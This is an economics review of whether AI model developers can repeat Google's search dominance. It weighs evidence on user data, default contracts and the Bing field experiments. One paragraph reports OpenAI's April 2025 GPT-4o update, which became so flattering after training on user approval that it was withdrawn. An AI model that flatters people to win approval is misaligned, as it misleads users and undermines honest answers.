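They also examined six capital-intensive industries, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Estimates put spending on AI infrastructure at $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. They calculate that recovering this over five years at a 5% net margin would take $16–32 trillion in annual revenue, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, however, thinks regulation kept railway, electricity and telephone companies from earning more. If he is right, those industries are a poor guide to a market without price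 controls.

Grogan (2026) makes the most radical version of this forecast in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that training a large model no longer gives a developer any lasting advantage. Most training text comes from the public web, which any developer can collect. Published papers explain the main techniques for cutting costs. Companies such as China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model Grogan credits with matching OpenAI's o1, publish open-weight models. A customer can replace one developer's API with another's in an afternoon.

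Distillation gives followers another way to catch up. Vipra and Korinek mentioned in 2023 that some open models had already learned from the outputs of closed ones. Google's search rivals had no such shortcuts.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue more cautiously for a similar conclusion. They accept that building the world's best model is extremely expensive, but they think building one nearly as good about six months later is cheap and will stay cheap. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and argue that a railway company would not have kept its monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

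They also rely on diminishing returns to computing power. Suppose, for example, that performance rises with the tenth root of the computing used in training. Doubling performance then takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computing, while reaching 90% of the leader's performance takes only 0.9¹⁰, or about a third, of the leader's computing. Whether this helps a follower commercially depends on how much customers value the last 10%. It may matter little to someone drafting emails but a great deal to a company that wants a model to finish a long programming task without mistakes.

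Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs matter only relative to the size of the market, and they consider even a $1 billion training run small beside the revenue it can open up. They argue that user data matters less now because developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and good practice environments, which a developer's engineers can build without a large user base. They allow that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

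Grogan calls the models interchangeable, but Goldstein and Salib think some people prefer Claude's manner, others find ChatGPT better at mathematics, and many customers will pay for both. Such differences help several developers survive, but they also make the price war less plausible, since a customer who prefers Claude will not leave to save a few cents. Goldstein and Salib nevertheless describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1% of it as profit. If their products really differed, the companies could probably charge enough to earn a higher margin.

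Freely available parameters do not make AI services identical. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with frontier-level capability. Business customers also need software that connects the model to their tools, enough computing capacity to get quick answers, and a supplier that accepts contractual obligations, none of which come with published parameters. Kimi K3's price reflected its quality, and after allowing for its speed and token use, it offered no clear saving over its closed rivals. The paper acknowledges that open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money.

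Grogan also declared the era over too early. In March 2026 he wrote that value no longer lay in models and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made a profit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report in *Three theses on AI value capture* that, within months, Anthropic told investors to expect quarterly revenue of $10.9 billion, more than double the previous quarter's, and its first operating profit. This growth shows that customers were still paying a great deal for closed models, though it does not rule out a later price war.

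Narayanan and Kapur think developers will avoid the price war by selling products built on their models. A product can remember past conversations, hold a company's documents and run part of the company's daily work, and a customer who left would lose all of that. Employees also get used to one assistant, and some become attached to it. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur worry most about AI agents that companies treat as digital workers. An agent that has worked with every team may hold information about the business that nobody wrote down, so the customer would find it very hard to stop using it.

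In this version of the forecast, developers make it hard to switch between products because customers can easily switch between models. Competition authorities that look only at chips, cloud computing and models could miss this. The developers would still have to beat Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that businesses already use.

### Developers compete while chips and cloud hold the power

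The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo agree that model developers will find it hard to lock in customers, who can switch instantly. They add that developers must buy from suppliers that have far more bargaining power and each hold a monopoly in their own layer of the supply chain.

Open-weight models limit what a developer can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, a million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model. Developers also depend on Nvidia and TSMC for advanced chips, and TSMC cannot add capacity quickly. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have reserved much of that capacity under multi-year contracts, so a newcomer cannot get it just by offering more money.

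Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare AI developers with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Developers have to keep spending their earnings on the next model, as EMI did to stay ahead of competitors before it needed a rescue by 1980.

They also consider whether AI could follow Google's path. They credit a data feedback loop for Google's victory over Microsoft, but doubt that model developers can build one with business customers, because the most useful data sits on the customers' own servers and corporate contracts usually forbid developers to train on it. Google also had far more search data than Microsoft by 2008, while the gap between the leading developers and their open-weight followers is smaller. They think programming may be an exception, because developers may be able to learn from use there.

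This conflicts with Santesteban less than it seems to, because he writes about consumers who ask questions through Google's own products, where no corporate contract keeps the data from the company. A data loop could therefore work for consumer assistants and fail for most business use.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the profit to go to organisations that use models well rather than to suppliers, because the hard part is usually reorganising the work. A tax authority could already use AI to flag suspicious returns, for example, but even with a slightly better model it would still have to justify each decision legally and handle appeals.

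The fullest official statement of this forecast is *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It tracks the best performance available at each price, which it calls the AI economic frontier. The number of developers with models on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. By contrast, the OECD describes chips and cloud computing as structurally concentrated. Both require huge investment and favour the largest firms, and customers find it costly to switch suppliers.

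The OECD is less sure that competition among models will last. It warns that companies active in several layers could favour their own models, bundle them with cloud services or give selected partners early access to the best ones, and it expects these risks to grow. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, who study the economics of innovation, give a theoretical reason for the same worry. They ask whether developers can keep their knowledge to themselves, and whether entrants need specialised infrastructure that established firms can ration. They believe tight control over that infrastructure will probably concentrate the market, even though AI is advancing rapidly.

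Their argument points to a weakness in the idea that model developers will keep competing while power concentrates among the companies that supply their computing. If the owners of chips and data centres can decide who gets computing, they can also decide how many developers survive. Google operates in every layer, so concentration in computing could help it in particular.

There are also reasons to doubt that the suppliers' power will last. Narayanan and Kapur consider the shortage of computing temporary, and in their historical cases a building boom usually led to excess capacity and thin profits. But they found two partial exceptions, and this forecast depends on both. They are cloud computing, where providers made it hard for customers to leave, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC has almost no rivals for the most advanced chips.

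Grogan's comparison between cloud services and models supports the exception for cloud. Moving a company's stored data to another cloud provider is slow and expensive, the company may have built its security and networks around the old one, and government customers need providers with official clearance. The case for chip design is less settled. Goldstein and Salib note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia, but decline to predict who will win.

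The forecasts differ most clearly on five points:

| | Google repeats search | A few developers survive | Models become interchangeable | Chips and cloud hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Gives Google a lead that compounds | Helps, but is not the main source of quality | Adds little; training on checkable problems matters more | Mostly stays with business customers |
| Defaults | Decide which assistant most consumers use | Add to the habits that protect a leader | Matter little when buyers compare models | Matter less than control of computing |
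| Training cost | Google can pay it from search profits | Rises until few can afford it | Deters rivals only at the very frontier | Passes developers' revenue to their suppliers |
| Copying | Does not give rivals an index or users | Keeps competition strong behind the frontier | Quickly removes any lead | Holds down model prices but not chip prices |
| Switching | Rare, because people keep what they are given | Possible, but habit slows it | Easy between models, harder between products | Easy between models, hard between cloud providers |

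## How much user data improves search and AI models

In a data feedback loop, extra data improves the product, and the better product wins users who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If either effect is weak, the leader gains little from being large. The Department of Justice considers both effects strong in search, while Google has long argued that extra data soon stops helping. Economists have measured the two effects separately, and the evidence that data improves the product is much better than the evidence that a better product wins users.

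### How data can tip a market

The economists Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller give the best-known theory of how user data can tip a market toward one firm in *Competing with Big Data* (2021). They call a market data-driven if knowing more about users makes the next improvement cheaper. In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to spend on improving their products, and the firm with more users pays less for the same improvement.

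Suppose an improvement costs the leader $10 million and its rival $30 million. The rival could launch the better product and win some users, but the leader could then match it for a third of the price and win them back. A rival that expects this won't spend the money, and investors won't provide it. With no one chasing it, the leader has less reason to spend its own $10 million. The market tips toward the leader, and both firms innovate less than they would have if they had stayed close together. Good engineers may not rescue the rival, because it knows too little about users.

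The theory also implies that a firm that dominates one market may be able to take over a second if data from the first is useful there. This is the worry about Google and AI.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva, Prüfer and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to explain how Google overtook the much larger Yahoo. It argues that search was not yet data-driven in the 1990s, because neither company ranked pages by users' clicks. Google began using click data in 2001 and led the market by 2003. The dates fit the theory, but Google also supplied Yahoo's search results in those years, so the dates cannot separate the effect of click data from the effect of exposure through Yahoo.

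Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users from learning about one user in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). A search engine learns across users when it moves the third result for a query to the top for everyone because thousands of people clicked it. A music app learns about one user when it records that a listener skips every ballad. Learning across users helps the leader attract newcomers, because the product is better for them from the first day. Learning about one user makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't improve the product for newcomers.

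Search relies mostly on learning across users. A 2019 study of German search results, which Klein and colleagues cite, found that Google often varied its results by region but rarely by person.

### How much data improves search results

Judge Mehta found that Google had trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, and that Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect as much. The Department of Justice, which relies on this finding in its appeal brief, says user data helps a search engine decide which sites to crawl, interpret misspelled queries, rank pages and test new features. The court's finding does not show how much worse Bing is for having less data.

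Two studies of search logs measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Di He and colleagues (2017) compared logs of several hundred billion searches from two large engines and found that the rate rises with the number of past searches for a query, but each additional search adds less. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi (2023) found a similar improvement in Yahoo's data, and showed that quality improves faster when the engine can also track individual users.

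Search logs alone can be misleading, because common queries are often easy. Nearly everyone who types "facebook.com" wants the same page, so a high click-through rate for that query doesn't prove that the engine learned anything from millions of earlier searches. A cleaner test would keep the queries the same and change only the amount of data.

Cliqz, a Munich search company, tested how the amount of click data affects search results for Klein and colleagues in April 2020, two days before announcing its closure. Its engineers drew 5,000 queries from a week of searches by German users. They produced results for each query using twelve amounts of data, from the full record of past clicks down to a thousandth of it, while keeping the index and ranking algorithm the same. They had first sorted the queries by popularity, because a few are very common and most are rarely repeated.

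| Distinct queries, most popular first | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Klein and colleagues then had people rate the top five results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters, two research assistants and several hundred paid online workers, did not know which engine or how much data had produced each list.

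For the three more popular groups, ratings rose until Cliqz had about 20% of its data and then levelled off. For the two rare groups, which made up 74% of searches, ratings were much lower and were still rising when Cliqz used all its data. The same pattern appeared when Klein and colleagues counted how many of Cliqz's top five results were also in Google's. According to the supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Cliqz returned no results for about half of the rated queries when it used 1% of its click data, and for 3% when it used all of it. Google and Bing always returned results.

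Raters also compared the three engines directly. On popular queries, Cliqz was about as good as Google, so a small company could write a competitive algorithm. On rare queries, Cliqz was far behind, while Google's ratings dropped only slightly. Google's larger index could explain part of that gap, but Cliqz's index did not change in the experiment, so at least some of its weakness on rare queries came from a lack of data.

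The method probably exaggerates the loss, however. When the engineers cut the data, they multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down. A page with ten clicks for a given query kept five at the 50% level, but a page with one click lost it even at the 90% level. An engine that really lost half of its users would keep about half of those single clicks, which are most of its data on rare queries. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller data sets, which would have made it worse, and because cutting the data evenly left out the random noise of small samples. It isn't clear whether the rounding or these omissions had the larger effect. Klein and colleagues also say their experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data.

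The 74% figure also needs care, because whether a query is rare depends on which engine's searches are counted. A query that Cliqz's users typed once a week may reach Google thousands of times a year. He et al. studied much larger engines and found that popular queries accounted for most searches. An entrant faces more rare queries than an established engine does, so it has more to gain from someone else's data.

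A Chinese experiment came closer to testing what happens when a small search engine loses a larger one's data. Klein and colleagues report that Lei, Chen and Sen worked with an engine that had been using data from the market leader. When the smaller engine stopped using that data for a random group of users, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%, though it still had its own data.

### The evidence from Bing's logs

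*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed estimate of what data is worth to an established rival. Using internal Bing logs shared by Microsoft, the researchers sampled 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of anyone using in the previous year, and followed each for a year as people began to search for it.

Tracking the same query over time avoids comparing easy queries with hard ones, but the people who type it may change. On the day of a news event, many will click through to read the story. A month later, someone may only want to check the date, without clicking anything. So Allcott and colleagues counted only the changes in click-through rate that they could trace to Bing putting a different page at the top. This assumes that extra data on a query can help only by changing which results appear and in what order. They consider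 the assumption plausible but strong, and call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

They fitted the results to a curve:

r(n) = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, and r(n) is the expected click-through rate on the top result. α is the rate at n = 1, where the second term is zero. β scales the gain from additional searches, and θ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as n grows. The estimates are α = 0.1811, β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.9458.

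For a query with 100 earlier searches, (100^0.0542 − 1)/0.0542 is about 5.23. Multiplying by β gives 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points, and adding that to 18.1% gives a rate of 21.0%. At 5,000 searches the rate is about 24.2%, so the first 100 searches add 2.9 points and the next 4,900 add about 3.2.

The curve is close to logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds a similar amount even though each additional search adds less than the one before. Going from one search to two adds 0.4 percentage points, and going from 2,500 to 5,000 adds 0.6. The larger engine's advantage from data therefore depends on how many doublings separate it from the smaller one. On American desktop computers, Google has about eight times Bing's searches, or three doublings. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about one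 more click on the top result per 77 searches.

By contrast, a newcomer with a thousandth of Google's queries would be ten doublings behind, and the same curve would put the gap at roughly 4 to 6 points. This is only an illustration, but it fits Judge Mehta's finding that even a small amount of data can make a meaningful difference to an engine that has little.

The earlier log studies found gains of similar size. A study by He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points when a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve. Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve. The reasonably close agreement among three data sets from different engines is reassuring, since the Bing estimate relies on many assumptions.

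The estimate also comes entirely from new queries, few of which ever become popular, so the upper end of the curve is partly extrapolation. The main version ignores what an engine learns from similar queries, although Allcott and colleagues got much the same answer when they allowed for it. More than 38.7% of Bing's searches were for terms that people typed fewer than 100 times in a year, so data is still scarce for a large share of searches. The logs end in January 2023, a month before Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing.

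### Whether better results bring in more users

Allcott and colleagues used the curve to simulate American desktop search with two engines, Google with 88.9% of users and Bing with the rest. They then made Bing's results as good as they would be if it had data from the whole market. Google's share was still 88.9%, and the average consumer gained about one cent a year.

Part of the reason is that Bing improves only a little, and part is that users barely respond to the improvement. In the team's field experiment, even showing Bing's results in reverse order had no statistically detectable effect on how many people kept using it. Most Google users also never open Bing, so they wouldn't notice that it had got better. But data sharing barely changes Google's share even in a version of the simulation where every user pays attention, can switch freely and knows how good both engines are. The share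 is 75.7% without sharing and 75.6% with it.

Allcott and colleagues also used the simulation to test the feedback loop. If the loop were strong, a rival that won users for some other reason, such as a new default, would improve and then win still more. They found that this second round added only about 1% to the original change in market share.

Their estimate of how users respond to quality is imprecise, so they also ran the simulation with the strongest response that their data allowed. The effects of data sharing grew but stayed small. However, they studied only desktop computers, and the experiment lasted about two months, while a reputation for bad results might take years to build up. They also left out the chance that a rival with better data would attract investment and improve in other ways, which is central to the theory of Prüfer and Schottmüller. Nor did they model how Google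 might respond to protect its lead, which could shrink the effects. Matthew Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation, and three of his co-authors used to work at Microsoft's research arm.

Klein's and Allcott's findings are compatible because they concern different steps in the feedback loop between data and users. Klein and colleagues asked people to rate search results and found that more data makes a small engine better at rare queries. Allcott and colleagues studied how users respond when an engine improves and found that their behavior changes very little. A company like Cliqz could therefore give much better answers with Google's data and still have hardly any users. The two teams also studied engines of very different sizes, and Bing, which Allcott's team studied, was already past the point where more data helps most.

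They disagree, though, about what this means. Klein and colleagues suggest that moderate differences in quality could turn into drastic differences in market share, because search is free and people have little reason to use anything but the best. Pollock's simple model converges on monopoly because it makes the same assumption, which the experiment with real users doesn't support. Klein and colleagues also call data sharing a necessary condition for competition, though probably not a sufficient one. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that sharing would help.

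Klein and colleagues also see Bing's recent history as a sign that algorithms matter less than data. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and added its technology to Bing in February 2023, which they treat as a huge improvement in Bing's algorithm, but worldwide market shares had hardly moved by September 2024. That result is at least as consistent with users not responding much to quality of any kind.

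In search, the feedback loop between user data and quality looks too weak to explain why Google's share stayed so high. Data probably matters most as a barrier for newcomers, so Judge Mehta's order that Google share some of its data could help newcomers more than it helps Bing.

### What AI models learn from their users

Language models learn mostly from public web pages rather than from their users. Developers discard much of that text, so its volume is not all that matters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies ruling, cites an expert witness who described a data set that its creators had filtered down to 0.14% of the original.

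Google has an advantage in training data. It trains Gemini partly on pages stored by its search crawler, and the ruling cites an internal document that describes Common Crawl, the main public alternative, as much smaller, at just over 3 billion pages. User data contributes to this advantage only indirectly, by helping search engines choose which sites to crawl.

User data matters more in the later stage of training, when developers turn the model into an assistant. Developers can study conversations to see what people ask for and where the model fails, for example when someone keeps rephrasing the same question. They can also train directly on ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic started asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and programming sessions. Neither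 company trains on business customers' data by default.

Ratings of a model's answers clearly help improve it, but a developer can buy them even if it has no users. In 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

The best small-scale test of conversation data uses Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. Conversations seem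 to teach a model what a particular audience asks and likes, which is commercially useful, without making it much more capable at other things.

Training on users' approval can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI, which had more thumbs-up and thumbs-down data than anyone else, used it as a new training signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that the new signal had probably helped to weaken the one that kept flattery in check, and that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

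Usage data may be most valuable for coding agents. An agent's trace records which files it read, what it changed, which commands it ran, whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the result, which is much more information than a click provides. Cursor, a programming tool company, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. The feature handled over 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

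This is good evidence that usage data can improve a coding product, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo may be right to treat programming as an exception to their doubts about data loops. But Cursor compared a new model with an old one, rather than models trained on different amounts of data. Its figures therefore don't show how much worse a competitor's model would be with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic, which would still be 4 million requests a day.

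Comparing the leading developers gives a rougher test. Judge Mehta's ruling cites Google's March 2025 estimates that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta's assistant more than 200 million, Gemini's app about 140 million and DeepSeek 50 million. ChatGPT had more than eight times Gemini's traffic but did not pull away in quality, as it should have if conversation data were decisive. Mehta found that developers were constantly competing for the lead, and by the end of 2025 Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI. Meta's models were not at the frontier either, despite its assistant's large audience.

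Google's advantage in search data did not automatically carry over to AI. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes Judge Mehta's conclusion that the evidence did not show that Google's AI answers were better because Google had more user-interaction data, and if anything pointed the other way. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of data, because the companies also differ in computing power, staff and methods. They make it unlikely that user data was the main source of quality in 2025, but they don't show that it adds nothing or that it will stay minor as developers run out of other ways to improve.

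To measure how much user data improves an AI model, a developer would need to run an experiment like Cliqz's, training the same model several times with different amounts of user data and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this for a frontier model because they lack both the logs and the money to repeat the training, and a developer that did it would have little reason to share the results with competitors. The public evidence consists mostly of small tests like the Arena one and companies' reports about their own products, and none of it is as precise as the curve for Bing.

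### Memory of one user

An assistant can improve for one person without its model changing. In the simplest form, the software saves notes from past conversations ("vegetarian", "writes for a medical journal", "prefers short answers") and adds the relevant ones to each new request. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on all of a user's past chats. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, this is learning about one user.

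An assistant's memory of its users affects competition differently from the click data that search engines collect. Other people's histories don't improve the assistant for a new user, so memory doesn't help a leader win newcomers. It does help the leader keep existing customers, who would lose their history if they switched. If every company's assistant has a memory, each becomes harder to leave, and market shares tend to stay where they are. Whether one assistant dominates then depends on who was ahead when people's histories began to build up.

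How much personal data protects AI companies from competitors depends on how quickly its benefits level off. If someone mainly wants recipes or help with letters, a few facts about them may provide most of the gain. Someone who has spent a year on a research project with an assistant may lose far more by starting again with another. Narayanan and Kapur worry about a stronger version of this problem, in which AI agents know a company's unwritten habits.

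The search studies are little help in estimating how much a user's history with an AI assistant keeps them from leaving. Klein and colleagues deliberately used unpersonalised results. Schaefer and Sapi's finding that personal information speeds up learning is the closest evidence, but it concerns ranking web pages. Comparing users with long and short histories would not work, since heavy users probably liked the assistant more to begin with. A developer could get a better estimate by turning memory off for a random group of users for a month and counting how many left.

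### Assistants that search the web

User data also reaches AI through the search index. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains why training alone can't give a model all the information it needs. A model has no information from after its training, and retraining takes weeks or months. It also stores information imperfectly, so it is fairly reliable on subjects that appeared often in its training data but struggles with obscure ones. When it lacks the information to answer, it may make up something plausible.

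Developers deal with this through grounding, or giving the model outside information to base its answer on. The assistant turns the user's request into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine, and writes an answer from the pages that come back, often with links. A Microsoft witness told the court that assistants treat search results as fact, so bad results lead directly to bad answers.

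Grounding matters most for obscure questions, and Klein and colleagues found that click data also helps most with these questions. An assistant that sends them to a search engine with little data will have the same weaknesses as the engine. The Department of Justice argues on similar grounds that AI companies face the same disadvantage in scale as any other company trying to compete in search.

OpenAI's experience supports this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that the company had started building its own search index because of quality problems with outside suppliers. In 2025 he said OpenAI was still years away from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. Google, by contrast, grounds Gemini with an internal system called FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Google Search but returns fewer and lower-quality pages. Outside companies can pay to ground their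 models on Google's results through its cloud service, but they get only information from the results, not the ranked list. The Gemini app also gets parts of other search features that outsiders do not.

Google has asked to delay sharing index and user data while it appeals, arguing that sharing would cause it irreparable harm. Santesteban considers this an implicit admission that these assets are central to competition in AI answers. It may be, but a company would probably also fight to keep data that was worth only a little to its rivals. He also points out that Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. That is about eleven times ChatGPT's annual volume at its March 2025 pace, and Google can turn more and more of those searches into AI answers.

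But AI may also make click data less necessary. FastSearch relies on ranking signals called RankEmbed, which come from a model that Google trained on search logs and human ratings. The model needed only about a hundredth as much data as Google's earlier ranking models, yet it gave better results, especially for rare queries. A model that understands language can recognise that a page answers a question even if no one has clicked on it. The exact order of results also matters less for a chatbot, which can read ten and ignore the bad ones, than for a person, who usually looks at the first few.

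Judge Mehta found in 2024 that AI had not yet "eliminated or materially reduced the need for user data" in search. RankEmbed suggests that the amount needed may be falling, but a rival would still need a fresh index. An AI assistant needs that index only for some requests, since it can shorten a cover letter or fix a bug in pasted code without searching the web.

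## What defaults and paid distribution do

Google's largest search expense is paying other companies to make it the default. In 2021 it paid them $26.3 billion, which the Department of Justice says was almost four times its other search costs combined. Google says most people would choose it anyway, but such large payments make more sense if being the default also keeps people from finding out that they would be happy with another search engine. A field experiment with Bing suggests that this is a large part of what Google is paying for.

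### The contracts

Google's first licence with Apple let Apple offer other search engines too. In 2005 Google began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default in Safari, Apple's browser. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to pick a different default and still get paid, but Google refused. In 2022 Google paid Apple $20 billion.

Google needed a different approach for Android phones, because it gives the operating system away and any company can build a phone with it. But phone makers need a licence for Google's apps, most importantly the Play Store. The licence was free but came with conditions, and Google also paid money under a second set of contracts.

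| Partner | What Google gave | What the partner agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Share of advertising revenue | Google as the only default in Safari |
| Makers of Android phones | Free licence for the Play Store and other Google apps | Google's search bar on the home screen, with Chrome and the Google Search app preloaded |
| Samsung, Motorola, Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile | Share of advertising revenue | Google as the default in agreed places, and no preloading or promotion of a similar rival |

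The app licence formally allowed phone makers to add rival browsers and search bars, but only Samsung did, because the others thought two apps for the same job made a phone worse. The revenue-sharing contracts were also optional, but phone makers and carriers would have lost too much money by refusing them.

These contracts covered half of American searches. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is the default without paying anyone. Google handled 89% of all American searches, so roughly a fifth reached it through neither a paid default nor Chrome. Many of those searches probably came from Windows users avoiding Bing.

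### The field experiment

Allcott and colleagues, who also analysed Bing's logs, ran the experiment in the spring of 2024. They recruited Americans from an online survey panel who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who used one search engine consistently and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

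| Group | People | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Saw instructions about bookmarks | 1% of searches went to Bing |
| Forced choice | 149 | Had to name a default engine and got help setting it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Paid trial | 1,059 | Got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose again without payment | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |
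| Changed default | 136 | Got an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% accepted, and 46% of those who switched still used Bing after two months |

Almost nobody left Google when forced to choose a search engine, even though the forced choice removed any effort or forgetfulness that might have kept them there. A third of the people who had switched to Bing for the two-week paid trial kept it when they later faced the same choice. That comparison slightly favors Bing, because the people who accepted the money probably already disliked it less. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the entire paid group, including the people who had turned the money down, against 2.5% in the forced-choice group.

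Using Bing also improved people's opinion of it. Before the trial, Google users rated it far below Google, and two weeks of use closed about a third of the gap. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Some participants instead received a deliberately worse Bing, with its results in reverse order. After using it, they rated the relevance of its links slightly lower than they had rated Bing's before the trial, so Google users had apparently expected Bing to be about as bad as this reversed version.

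The group that changed its default also shows the effect of inertia. Of those who had switched, 66% were still on Bing after one week, 60% after two and 46% after two months. Among those who stayed, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% said that they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. Bing's share of searches across the whole group settled at 40%, compared with 22% in the paid trial, where everyone had to choose a search engine again.

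Many people hardly cared which search engine they used, since offering $1 was enough to move 31% of searches to Bing for two weeks. Others cared more, and even $25 moved only 74% of searches.

Of the 65 Bing users in the sample, 14% switched to Google when the researchers made them choose a search engine. Paying them to use Google for two weeks made no further difference, since they already knew what it was like.

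### What different remedies would do

Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of how people choose a search engine. A fraction φ of people never think about the setting and keep whatever engine they start with. Everyone else eventually makes a choice, and a fraction S of them picks Bing. Leaving out the effort of changing the setting, which the researchers value at less than a cent, Bing's share is:

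- (1 − φ) × S if Google is the default
- φ + (1 − φ) × S if Bing is the default

They estimate φ at 34%. Among Chrome users, S is 2.7% when people go by their existing opinion of Bing, and 18% once they have tried it. If every Chrome user knew both engines well, Bing would get about 12% of them (0.66 × 18) with Google as the default, about 46% (34 + 12) with Bing as the default, and 18% if everyone had to choose. The default alone could therefore change Bing's share by 34 points.

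The team then simulated American desktop search under several policies. The last column shows how much better or worse off the average user would be, which the team inferred from the payments people accepted or refused.

| Policy | Google's share | Change per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | none |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Choice screen in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
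| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone informed, attentive and free to switch at no cost | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A choice screen in Chrome lowers Google's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because people pick the engine they know. Adding one to Edge as well helps Google slightly, since many Edge users prefer it. Making Bing the default everywhere lowers Google's share by 39 points, but it leaves many people who strongly prefer Google on an engine they don't like. The $73 loss is based on the assumption that nobody values their favourite engine at more than $25 per two weeks. With a limit of $50, the loss rises to about $110.

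The delayed choice screen lowers Google's share by 15 points without making users worse off, since people try Bing before they decide. It would be awkward to impose because a court or regulator would have to make every new browser open with an engine that most people don't want, and Microsoft would be the obvious beneficiary.

Allcott and colleagues use the Bing default to approximate a ban on Google's payments, assuming that Bing would then outbid other engines for the defaults. That assumption is doubtful because Apple's Eddy Cue testified that no price would have persuaded Apple to preload Bing. Apple might keep Google as its default without being paid, in which case Google would save $20 billion a year and lose no users. The 39 points are better read as the most that a payment ban could achieve on desktop computers.

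### How far to trust the experiment

The experiment covered only desktop computers, because parts of it would not have worked on phones. Google's share is highest on phones, and changing the search engine setting is hardest there, so the effort of switching may matter more. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general. They also filled in surveys for money, so they may respond more than others to a $10 offer or to the rewards Microsoft pays for using Bing.

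Because some of the groups were small, the large gaps between them are much more reliable than the exact percentages. The 1.2% in the forced-choice group is about two people out of 149, so the true figure could easily be 3 or 4%, though it is very unlikely to be 20%. The 46% in the changed-default group comes from about 110 people, so it could be off by nearly ten points in either direction.

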